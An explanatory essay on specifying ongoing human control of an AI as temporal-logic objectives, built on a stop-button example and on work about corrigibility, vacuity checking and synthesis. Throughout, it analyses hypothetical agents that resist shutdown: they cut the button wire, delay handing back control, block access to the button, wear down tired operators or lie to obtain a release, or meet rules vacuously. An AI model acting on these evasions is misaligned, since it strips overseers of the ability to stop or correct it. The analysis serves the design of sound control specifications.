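# Specifying Ongoing Human Control as a Temporal Objective

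## The question and the terms it needs

A requirement on an AI system can concern the final outcome or the whole course of events leading to it. An AI system can meet the requirement that humans end up in control by taking power from people now and returning it much later. That plan violates the requirement that humans remain in control as soon as the system takes power. Computer scientists have formal languages for requirements about the whole course of events, above all temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a circuit or program must behave for as long as it runs. They also have methods for training an agent on such requirements. It is less clear how much of "humans remain in control" these tools can capture, and how reliably training can make an agent comply.

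The wider aim is called corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Nayebi (2026) presents it as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, since a corrigible system only has to stay open to correction, shutdown and modification if it goes wrong. Soares and colleagues (2015) listed formal requirements for it. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2021), describes the narrow version, in which the agent lets people switch it off, doesn't tamper with the off-switch, repairs it if it breaks, and neither presses it nor persuades anyone else to.

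### Scoring a plan on how it unfolds

The same post sketches an agent with both an ordinary goal and a concern for human control. The goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless-sounding aim that a powerful optimiser might pursue at everyone's expense. The agent considers many possible plans and scores each one on how well it matches the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and on how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two scores, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and carries out the plan with the highest combined score.

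The paperclip score ranks future states, because it depends only on how the world looks after the plan is complete. Byrnes claims that nobody can reduce the control score to such a ranking. Suppose two plans end in the same state, with people in charge, but under one of them the agent first locks everybody out for a decade. A ranking of final states must rank the two plans equally, unless the final state carries some record of that decade. In the discussion under the post, Byrnes partly conceded the point. The laws of physics are reversible, so the exact position of every atom in 2050 fixes what happened before, and some ranking of those positions would work in principle, though it would be unfathomably complicated. This leaves the weaker claim that there may be no realistic way to define such a ranking.

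Byrnes drew the contrast more starkly in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A superintelligent AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might do best to imprison that person somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and then hand it over. An AI that wants the person to retain power continuously would presumably be corrigible to them. Byrnes called this a toy example and did not offer it as a good way to motivate a real system.

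Byrnes acknowledged that the 2021 sketch leaves a good deal open. The agent would have to learn the concept of humans remaining in control, perhaps from books and videos, and might then meet situations in which the concept breaks down. Byrnes was not confident that this is exactly the right concept, even if an agent could learn it properly. Caring about human control would also reduce performance, because an agent that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control.

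### Utility over states and utility over histories

Part of the background is an older argument about what capable agents must be like. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) asks why anyone should describe a rational agent by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. His answer begins with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one cent less, which is strictly worse than keeping that slice from the start. No utility function fits these preferences because they are circular.

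In a second example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Either the administrator's choices fit some fixed price per life, say $500,000, or spending the same money differently could save more people. Yudkowsky presents these cases as examples from a large family of theorems, which show that if an agent never wastes what it wants in this way, an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

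Both examples assume something about what the person wants. The administrator cares only about lives, not money, and the diner cares about which slice arrives. Byrnes suggests that the diner may instead have no interest in pizza and simply enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. If that enjoyment is worth paying a cent for, the same behaviour looks like skilful pursuit of what the diner wants.

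Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had made the point in general form in 2018. Let utility depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. Then pick any policy π, meaning any rule that tells the agent what to do after each history h, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if π chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step. No agent can collect more, so π maximises utility. The construction also works for a machine that only twitches and for the diner going round in circles. The research group AI Impacts argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others.

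*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Training provides one such force, because developers often reward AI systems for later results, and this selects against strategies that waste effort going in circles. This seems right as a prediction about many future systems, but the premise that outcomes are what counts then comes from the developers' choice of training, not from the theorems.

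A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thought it a misreading to say Yudkowsky held that advanced AI would care only about the distant future, since the 2017 essay openly states the administrator's goal as an assumption. Byrnes added a caveat to the post. A correction more relevant to the 2021 sketch came from a reader of *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, who noted that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already gone beyond final states. The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of its small scenario. Researchers could therefore already define utility over the whole course of events, but by Byrnes's account the problem was still open in 2021.

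Shah's construction therefore weakens Byrnes's position about as much as it weakens Yudkowsky's. "It is a preference over trajectories" (a trajectory being the full sequence of states and actions) describes both an agent that protects its off-switch and one that disables it every morning. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes agrees that utility functions are vacuous until someone adds constraints. The post itself shows how broad the category is, since the motivations it lists for an AI that does not care purely about outcomes include acquiring power and then turning it over to some person or institution. Whether or not that is a good motivation, people do not remain in control while the AI is acquiring the power. Somebody has to write a preference down before we can know which trajectories it favours.

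### The request for a formula

A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* objected that the proposal was far too abstract. Anyone who believes it coherent, the commenter wrote, should be able to imagine a toy environment that keeps the relevant properties and state the utility function for "the human remains in control" in mathematics, so that other people could look for faults in it. As long as the proposal stays in words, a critic must first build a precise version and may then be told it was the wrong one. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had tried harder and more concretely, without success, which is some evidence that the difficulty is real.

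Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise the concept. People recognise fuzzy concepts that extend over time, such as going to a football game, which combines immediate actions, later actions and expectations about how the afternoon will turn out. Byrnes reasoned that this must be possible because human brains do it, but had no mathematical theory of it and would not have published one for fear of misuse. Byrnes offered the sketch as a research direction, to rebut the view that the whole approach is doomed, and had become somewhat more sceptical of that direction since writing about it at greater length in 2023.

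The two sides are partly talking about different words. "In control" is a fuzzy concept, and Byrnes is probably right that no formula for it exists. "Remain" is much easier to formalize, because logicians have had precise notation for "at every moment" for decades. They can apply it once somebody has decided in which states humans count as in control. In a toy environment, a researcher can stipulate those states and then see how much formalizing "remain" achieves.

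### An agent with a stop button

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

The following MDP has four states. An agent does useful work, and humans can stop it with a button that the agent can disconnect.

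| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Working | work | Working (probability 0.9), or Pressed (0.1) if a human presses the button |
| Working | disconnect | Disconnected |
| Pressed | shut down | Off |
| Pressed | disconnect | Disconnected |
| Disconnected | work | Disconnected |
| Disconnected | reconnect | Working |
| Off | wait | Off |

A trajectory in this environment might begin Working, work, Working, disconnect, Disconnected, and it continues forever. A policy determines which action the agent takes, based on either the current state or the whole history so far. The choice can also be random, with fixed probabilities.

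A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. Here it is 1 whenever the agent works and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually compare endless streams of rewards by their discounted sums, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a chosen factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

We can compare three policies that start in Working. An obedient agent works until somebody presses the button and then shuts down. Its expected discounted reward V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, because it earns 1 now and is still working at the next step with probability 0.9. That gives V ≈ 5.26. An agent that disconnects the button immediately earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy, which earns about 9.53, is to work until somebody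 presses the button and then disconnect it, even though the reward has no term for the button.

Labels connect this model to logic. A label is a true-or-false statement attached to a state, and the labelling function specifies which labels are true in each state. Here, *connected* is true in Working, Pressed and Off, *pressed* is true only in Pressed, and *off* is true only in Off. Choosing labels is trivial in a model this small, but in a real deployment a label such as "humans are in control" would have to capture the entire fuzzy concept that Byrnes and the commenter argued about.

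### Always, eventually, next and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about a single infinite trajectory. It takes the labels, the usual connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and four operators:

- X p ("next") is true at a step if p is true one step later. X *off* means that the agent is off at the next step.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true now or at some later step. F *off* means that the agent is off sooner or later, with no deadline.
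- G p ("always") is true if p is true now and at every later step. G *connected* means that the button is never out of action.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that. *Connected* U *off* means that the agent does turn off at some point and leaves the button connected up to then.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Operators can nest, and their order affects the meaning. G F *connected* means that the button is connected at infinitely many steps, possibly with long gaps between them. F G *connected* means that from some step onward the button is connected at every step.

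We can now restate the opening contrast in these terms. One agent stays in Working forever. Another disconnects the button at once, works undisturbed for a thousand steps, then reconnects it and stays in Working from then on. Both trajectories satisfy F G *connected*, which fairly expresses "humans ultimately wind up in control" if control means a working button. Only the first trajectory, in which the button is never disconnected, satisfies G *connected*.

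The two formulas also differ in whether an observer can detect a violation. G *connected* is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Once the agent enters Disconnected, the formula is false, and nothing the agent does later can make it true. F G *connected* is a liveness property, so no finite history can violate it. However long the button has been disconnected, the agent might still reconnect it and leave it connected from then on. People who accepted a promise of eventual control could therefore never show from the agent's behavior so far that it had broken the promise.

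A deadline removes that problem. "The button is connected at step 1,000" is a safety property, because anyone can check it at step 1,000. But an agent can still satisfy it even if it keeps the button disconnected for the previous 999 steps.

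## Formulas for "humans stay in control" and what each permits

To test a formula for human control, we can look for a policy that satisfies it and still defeats its purpose. The stop-button environment is small enough to do this by hand. It first needs a few changes, so that disconnecting the button tempts the agent even before anybody presses it:

| State | Action | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
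| Working | keep working | 1 | Pressed (probability 0.01), otherwise Working |
| Working | cut the wire | 0 | Disconnected |
| Pressed | comply | 0 | Off |
| Pressed | cut the wire | 0 | Disconnected |
| Disconnected | stay | 2 | Disconnected |
| Disconnected | mend the wire | 0 | Working |
| Off | wait | 0 | Off |

The agent starts in Working. It produces twice as much in Disconnected, perhaps because it no longer pauses for inspections. The label c ("humans are in control") holds everywhere except Disconnected, p holds only in Pressed, and o only in Off. With the same discount factor of 0.9 as before, an agent that cares only about output does best by cutting the wire immediately and never mending it, which gives a discounted total of 18. Working until somebody presses the button and then complying gives about 9.2.

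### How often must humans be in control?

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, sorted requirements by how often something good has to happen. Take any test that an observer can run on a finite history, such as "the button is connected at the latest step", and repeat it after every step of the trajectory. A safety property requires the history to pass every time. The other basic classes are weaker or different demands on the same series of tests, and with this particular test they give four formulas about control:

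| Formula | Class | How often the history must pass |
|---|---|---|
| F c | guarantee | at least once |
| G F c | recurrence | infinitely often |
| F G c | persistence | every time from some point on |
| G c | safety | every time |

Every safety property is also a recurrence property and a persistence property, so the table gives the smallest class for each formula. Some natural requirements, such as "humans stay in control and the task eventually gets done", combine a safety property with a guarantee property. Manna and Pnueli call such combinations obligations.

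They hoped the classes would serve as a checklist, because people who specify a system easily leave something out. In their example, two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time. A system that never lets either program use the resource meets this requirement, because nobody wrote down that a waiting program must eventually get its turn. A requirement about human control can have the opposite gap if it requires something eventually but doesn't constrain the present. F c is the extreme case. The agent starts in Working, where c already holds, so every policy satisfies F c at the first step, including the one that cuts the wire and never mends it.

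### Control again and again, or control in the end

An agent can satisfy G F c by cutting the wire whenever somebody presses the button, then mending it at the next step and going back to work. Humans then have a connected button almost all the time but can never stop the agent with it.

G F c also permits long periods without control. Suppose the agent cuts the wire whenever it is in Working, and mends it with probability 0.001 at each step in Disconnected. The agent returns to Working infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula. Humans are in control at about one step in a thousand, and output averages 1.996 units per step, against a maximum of 2.

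F G c is stricter. An agent that cuts the wire at every press and always goes back to work will face infinitely many presses, so it violates F G c with probability 1. But F G c still permits an agent to evade the first million presses and comply with the next one. As Manna and Pnueli note, persistence formulas allow an arbitrary delay before a system stabilizes.

An agent that maximises output subject to F G c even has a standing reason to extend the delay. If it cuts the wire at once, stays in Disconnected for n steps, then mends the wire and obeys from then on, it earns about

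18 − 10.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

Each extra step of delay raises this total. It approaches 18 without reaching it, because only an agent that never returns control gets the full 18. So no policy is best under F G c, since the agent can always get a higher total by handing back control later.

### Control at every step

G c excludes both evasions. It becomes false as soon as the agent cuts the wire, so the only policy that satisfies it with certainty is to work until a press and then comply.

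This result depends partly on the example, where the agent has only two options in Pressed and one of them cuts the wire. If the agent could also ignore the press and keep working with the wire intact, G c would permit that. We would then need another rule, such as G(p → X o), which requires the agent to be off one step after a press. An agent can evade that rule by preventing the press. G c also depends on which states we label with c. If c stays true when the wire is intact but the button no longer does anything, the agent can satisfy the formula without leaving anyone in control.

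### Why an agent would not mend the wire

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an LTL objective as the probability that a trajectory satisfies the formula. Once the agent is in Disconnected, that probability is 0 for G c whether the agent mends the wire or leaves it cut, so the objective gives it no reason to mend. If output breaks the tie, the agent stays in Disconnected, because staying forever has a value of 20 and mending has a value of at most 16.2.

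An agent can end up in this position without a policy of disconnecting people. If it cuts the wire by mistake at one step in a thousand, it will do so before the first press in about 9% of runs. Real wires also break on their own. The narrow version of corrigibility that Byrnes described includes repairing a broken off-switch, but an agent pursuing G c has no reason to fix the switch once it has failed.

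The same indifference can hamper training. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares objectives by how they rank all policies, because training often fails to find the best policy and a ranking of the others is then a more useful signal. Under G c, a policy that cuts the wire for one step in every run scores 0, and so does a policy that cuts it forever. If training has found only these two policies, their scores don't show which is better.

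G F c and F G c don't have this fault, because the agent can still satisfy them from Disconnected and must repair the wire to do so. Adding F G c to G c has no effect, because every trajectory that satisfies G c also satisfies F G c. The combined formula is equivalent to G c and becomes impossible to satisfy at the same moment, so the demand for repair has to be a separate requirement.

### A separate rule for repair

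Lawyers often write rules that apply only after someone has breached another rule, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies one in Article 20 of the Act, which requires corrective action after a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order.

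The obvious translation into LTL fails, as Governatori (2014) shows in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. For the button, the translation would be

(G c ∧ ¬c) → F c,

intended as "if humans ought always to be in control and they are not, they must regain it later". But G c means that humans *are* in control now and at every later step, which is different from saying that they ought to be. It contradicts ¬c, so the condition is never true and the repair rule never applies.

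Governatori therefore adds an operator, written ⊗. The formula c ⊗ m is true if c holds at every step, or if c fails at some step and the remedy m holds then or later. If the remedy is that humans regain control, this is too lenient for the button in two ways. A trajectory in which the wire is cut and then mended satisfies the formula as fully as one in which it is never cut. One repair is also enough for the whole trajectory, so the agent can cut the wire, mend it, cut it again and leave it cut. Governatori claims only that the operator is adequate for the paper's legal example, where the first kind of leniency is intended because the law may excuse a breach that the offender makes good. For a stop button it seems wrong, because mending the wire afterwards doesn't help a person who has already pressed the button and found that it did not work.

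We can avoid the new operator by keeping two formulas and ranking them. The agent first maximises its chance of satisfying G c, then uses G(¬c → X c) to decide between policies that tie. The second formula requires that whenever humans lose control, they regain it one step later. An agent with these priorities never chooses to cut the wire, and if the wire breaks anyway, the agent mends it at once.

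A loophole remains because G c is still false after the repair. At the next press, the agent can cut the wire, mend it one step later, and do no worse on either formula than if it had complied.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests repair duties by forcing an agent off its route to a checkpoint and verifying that it then ought to return to the start, where it can try again. The equivalent test for the button would start the agent in Disconnected. The test would need to continue past the repair to the next press, or it would not detect the loophole.

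### Counting violations

Robotics engineers face a similar problem, because a robot often cannot satisfy all its rules at once. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that attaches a reward to each of several LTL formulas and looks for the trajectory with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. For the button, we might choose 100 for G c, 10 for F G c and 1 for G F c. An agent that never cuts the wire gets 111. After a violation, the agent can still get 11 if it mends the wire and eventually stops cutting it, 1 if it keeps cutting and mending forever, and nothing if it never mends it.

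The agent now has a reason to mend the wire, but not to do it soon, because each reward is all or nothing and the agent collects the same 11 however long it waits before mending it. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) instead adds up a violation cost over the whole run. If every step in Disconnected adds 1, the agent does best to mend the wire immediately. It also has a reason to comply with the next press, since another cut would add to the total, and this closes the loophole in the repair rule.

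Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents in a related way, penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations. According to Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), developers using this method had to tune the penalties by trial and error and had no guarantee that the best policy would violate the norms as little as possible. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the same three researchers later made each norm a separate objective so that some norms can take priority over others.

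Priority matters for the button too, because if a planner subtracts penalties from output, enough output can outweigh the penalty for a period without control. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) puts traffic rules in a strict order of priority and measures how badly a trajectory violates each one. With such an order, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one.

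Minimising the total number of violations turns "never disconnect the humans" into a quantity to optimise, even when control takes priority. Suppose the wire is worn and will fail for ten steps unless the agent disconnects it for one step to replace it. An agent that minimises time in Disconnected will disconnect it without asking anybody. This may be sensible maintenance, but by the same reasoning the agent should disconnect people whenever it predicts that doing so will keep them in control for longer overall.

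A supervisor that judges one action at a time does not make this trade. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes one that filters out forbidden actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. If every available action breaks a rule, it recommends those that break the rules least. With a rule against cutting the wire, it would block the replacement, because the agent could keep working instead. The ten-step failure would then happen, since the supervisor never lets the agent decide that a disconnection is worthwhile.

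### Degrees of "always"

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, change the logic itself. They keep the formulas of LTL but replace the two truth values, true and false, with five. The value of "always c" is a row of four ordinary truth values, for G c, F G c, G F c and F c:

| What happens to the wire | G c | F G c | G F c | F c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never cuts it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
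| The agent cuts it, but eventually mends it for good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent cuts and mends it forever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent eventually cuts it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth value, 0000, would mean that humans are never in control, which cannot happen here because the agent starts in Working. The candidate formulas are thus steps on one scale, from 1111 at the top to 0000 at the bottom. An agent that maximises its value on this scale has a reason to mend the wire after a violation, because 0111 is better than 0001.

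The scale is coarse because Tabuada and Neider wanted a logic that doesn't require the designer to supply costs or weights. They show that a formula built only from G and F cannot distinguish one failure from a thousand if it ignores the order of events. A disconnection of one step and a disconnection of a million steps both get 0111, so the agent has to repair the wire eventually but has no deadline.

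Robust LTL is more helpful when a requirement depends on an assumption. Suppose the designers can promise human control only as long as nothing outside the system damages the wire. They write G a → G c, where a means "no outside damage at this step" and c means "humans are in control at this step". In ordinary LTL, a single storm that damages the wire makes G a false, so the implication is true whatever the agent does. In robust LTL, if outside damage occurs only finitely often, the implication is fully true only if humans also lose control at most finitely often.

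### Control until humans release it

Operators might also decide to retire the button and let the agent run without it, which would violate G c even if everyone agreed to it. If we add a label r for steps at which humans release control, "control until humans release it" seems to be c U r.

The formula c U r requires humans to release control eventually. If they never do, the agent violates the formula even if it always obeyed. If somebody presses the button before a release and the agent complies, it enters Off, where presumably no release will happen, so complying makes the formula false. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying c U r therefore has a reason to obtain a release and to avoid shutdown until it has one.

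The weak until operator, W, removes this pressure. The formula c W r is true if c U r is true or if c holds forever. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) uses a classification in which c U r is a guarantee property and c W r is a safety property. Manna and Pnueli use weak until to express precedence. Here it means that if humans ever lose control, a release must come at or before that step. Of the formulas considered so far, c W r fits voluntary handover best.

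The formula c W r places no limits on what happens after the release, so a single release ends the requirement for good. It also doesn't restrict how the agent obtains the release. An agent could keep the wire intact and ask for a release at every step. If a tired operator agrees with probability 0.001 each time, the agent has a 63% chance of obtaining a release within a thousand requests, and it satisfies c W r throughout. An agent that lies about what the release involves also satisfies the formula, as does one that fills in the release form itself, if r only records that somebody has filled in the form.

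We could define r more narrowly, as "humans release control freely and know what they are giving up". Somebody would then have to decide whether r holds in each state. That depends partly on whether the operators could have refused, and so on what would have happened if they had. An LTL formula describes only what does happen on a single trajectory, so it cannot determine whether they could have refused unless the label already includes that information.

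## Obeying a shutdown rule by preventing the instruction

The rule G(p → X o) requires the agent to be off one step after every press. An agent can satisfy it with certainty by cutting the wire before anybody presses the button. No press then registers, so p stays false. An "if p, then q" statement is false only when p is true and q is false, so the implication holds at every step even though the agent never turns off. Logicians call this satisfying the formula vacuously.

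With the previous section's outputs, the most productive policy was to cut the wire at once, for a discounted total of 18. That policy already satisfies the rule, so adding the rule changes neither the agent's best policy nor its total.

The rule makes the agent's behaviour worse in the first version of the example, where the best policy was to disconnect the button only after a press. Because the rule forbids disconnecting after a press, the agent now does best to disconnect before any press, which still earns more than obeying. People therefore lose the use of the button at the first step instead of at the first press.

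We could try to repair the rule by adding G c, which forbids cutting the wire. We could also let p record a finger on the button instead of a signal in the wire, so the agent would violate the rule by ignoring somebody who pushes a dead button. But an agent can evade both repairs by keeping people away from the button. Suppose it can also block access while in Working, which guarantees that it stays in Working and still produces 1 per step. The wire is intact and nobody presses the button, so the agent satisfies both formulas and earns 10, against about 9.2 for an agent that leaves the button within reach. A designer could add a label for access to the button, but would have to foresee every such method.

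### Checking for vacuous success

Hardware engineers ran into this fault in the 1990s through model checking, in which a program tests whether a model of a system satisfies a temporal formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. The paper traces the problem to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" (the antecedent is the if-part of an implication). It also quotes researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

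The usual check for vacuous success replaces part of the formula and tests whether the system still satisfies the result. If no replacement makes a difference, that part was irrelevant. When the part occurs only once, a single replacement by "true" or "false" is enough. In the shutdown rule, G(p → X o), replacing X o with "false" gives G(p → false), or equivalently G ¬p, "nobody ever presses the button". The wire-cutting agent satisfies this too, so its success had nothing to do with turning off. An obedient agent fails the altered formula because some of its trajectories contain a press, so its success on the original rule is not vacuous.

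An agent can pass this check while giving up little reward. Suppose it works for one step and then cuts the wire. In 1% of runs, somebody presses the button during that step and the agent complies. Those runs violate G ¬p, so the agent passes the check. In the other 99%, nobody can ever stop the agent, and it still earns about 17 of the possible 18.

The check can also raise unnecessary alarms. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers reportedly do not regard every vacuity as a problem. This is plausible for safety rules, since a rule about emergencies may go unused in a good system.

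### A robot that blocks the way

Formal synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller from a specification rather than testing an existing system, has the same fault as model checking. The designer writes an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the system must deliver. The tool looks for a strategy under which every trajectory satisfies "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

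*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a synthesis tool that did much the same in a small maze. The maze has three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. One robot starts in the lower right corner and must keep visiting both that corner and the upper left corner forever. A second robot starts in the lower left corner. The robots take turns, starting with the second, and on each turn a robot can move to an adjacent free cell or stay where it is.

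If the second robot may do anything at all, it can park in the middle column and make the task impossible. The designer therefore assumes that it has a task of its own, which is to visit the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. To do that, it must keep clearing the middle column. The intended solution then goes as follows:

1. The first robot waits in the lower right corner until the second has gone up through the middle column.
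2. It moves into the lower middle cell and waits there until the second robot reaches the upper right corner.
3. It moves up, then left to its goal.
4. The robots take turns in the same way on the way back.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool. In the strategy it returned, the first robot waits while the second goes up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can then no longer reach that corner, which it needs for its own task. This makes the assumption false, so the specification is satisfied even though the first robot never gets to the upper left corner. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first permanently blocks it by parking in the middle column instead.

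The tool's algorithm counts a strategy as winning if the robot either does its task or makes the assumption false. The tool had no incentive to obstruct anybody, but an agent that gets more output when disconnected has the same loophole and a reason to use it.

### Keeping the other side's task possible

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the strategy allows, the environment must still be able to play so that it fulfils its part. In symbols, let L be the set of trajectories that the strategy allows, A the set of trajectories on which the assumption holds, and pfx the operation that collects all finite beginnings. The requirement is

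pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A).

Every history that can arise under the strategy must be the start of some trajectory that satisfies the assumption. A robot that parks forever in the lower left corner violates this requirement, because the second robot can then never return to that corner.

The matching requirement for the button is that a press must still be possible after every history in which nobody has yet pressed it. An agent that permanently cuts the wire or always blocks access fails this requirement. The agent that works for one step before cutting the wire passed the vacuity check, but it fails here because the requirement applies after every such history.

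To find strategies of this kind, Majumdar and colleagues changed the standard algorithm for GR(1), a class of specifications in which the system and the environment each have a list of goals to reach infinitely often. The standard algorithm has three nested loops, each of which enlarges or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing, or reaches a fixed point. A state counts as winning if the system can make progress towards its own goal from there. It also counts as winning if the system can keep the environment from reaching the environment's goal indefinitely, which is why the algorithm allows blocking strategies.

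The new algorithm has a fourth loop inside the other three. The system may temporarily keep the environment from meeting its goals, but only in states from which some path leads to the system's goal, and the system must use its own moves to follow that path. This restriction alone guarantees non-conflictingness only when the system cannot meet its goals without the environment meeting its own. In other cases, Majumdar and colleagues add the missing environment goals to the system's list. This does not change the meaning of the implication, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if A, then both A and B".

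The extra loop doesn't change how the cost grows with the size of the problem. With d nested loops of alternating kinds and n states, the computation takes on the order of n to the power d/2, rounded up, which is n² for both three and four loops. In practice, the new algorithm was about ten times slower on the mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
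| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

With three loops, the finished strategy was to block the second robot in every one of these mazes. Majumdar and colleagues then made blocking ineffective by letting the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first. In the 3 × 20 maze, the finished strategies then had 3,926 and 6,000 states. Most of the earlier difference in size seems to have arisen because a parked robot has very little to keep track of.

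### Why no formula for single trajectories can replace the requirement

Majumdar and colleagues give a short argument that no omega-regular objective can express non-conflictingness, so we cannot simply write it into the specification and keep the old algorithm. Omega-regular objectives are the requirements on infinite trajectories that a finite automaton can check, and they include everything that LTL can express.

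The argument compares two game graphs. In the first, the environment's goal is a state called q5, which can be reached from every other state, so the graph is non-conflicting. The second graph allows only one trajectory, which passes through q0 and q1 and then cycles through q2, q3 and q4 forever. That trajectory is also possible in the first graph, so an objective that judges trajectories one at a time and accepts every trajectory of the first graph must also accept the second graph. But q5 can't be reached in the second graph, so that graph is not non-conflicting.

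The button gives the same result if we treat a press as a free human choice. In one possible trajectory, an obedient agent stays in Working forever because nobody ever presses the button. An agent that blocks access to the button also stays in Working forever. Any LTL formula over c, p and o that is true on every trajectory of the obedient agent is therefore also true of the agent that blocks access.

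With the fixed 1% chance of a press, we could rule out the blocking agent by adding F p, "somebody eventually presses". An obedient agent would satisfy F p with probability 1, while the blocking agent would violate it. But real operators mostly press a stop button when something goes wrong, so an agent that worked faultlessly might never satisfy F p, and it would have a reason to make something go wrong. The formula c U r had a similar defect, since it gave the agent a reason to obtain a release.

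Majumdar and colleagues note that a branching-time logic, which also covers possible continuations, can express the requirement. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) shows another way to handle it. In an obliging game, the system must satisfy a strong objective on every trajectory and, after every finite history, keep a weak objective achievable with the environment's help. For the button, the strong objective could be the shutdown rule and the weak one F p. The agent must then leave it possible for someone to press the button, though nobody has to.

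Hausmann and Piterman turn such a game into an ordinary one on a larger graph. The system player must propose a complete continuation that satisfies both objectives. The environment player can either follow the continuation to check that it does, or deviate at one of the environment's own moves and demand a new one. For omega-regular objectives, these continuations have finite descriptions, so the larger graph is finite. An ordinary objective is therefore enough, provided the designer can also change the game graph.

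### What else a good controller should do

Bloem and colleagues had already set out four goals for a synthesised system. The implication "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" meets only the first. The last column applies the four goals to the stop button.

| Goal | Meaning | For the button |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Deliver the guarantee whenever the assumption holds | Turn off after a press |
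| Don't be lazy | Deliver as much of it as possible even when the assumption fails | If the wire breaks by itself, turn off when people signal in another way |
| Never give up | If success is not certain, still try | Attempt a shutdown even if it may fail |
| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumption | Leave the wire intact and the button within reach |

They compared eleven approaches and found that none met all four goals. One approach calls in a human operator ahead of time when the controller may be unable to keep its guarantee. They credited it with never giving up and, in part, with being correct, but not with cooperation. A system can be designed to hand control to people when it may fail and still have no reason to let them interrupt it at other times.

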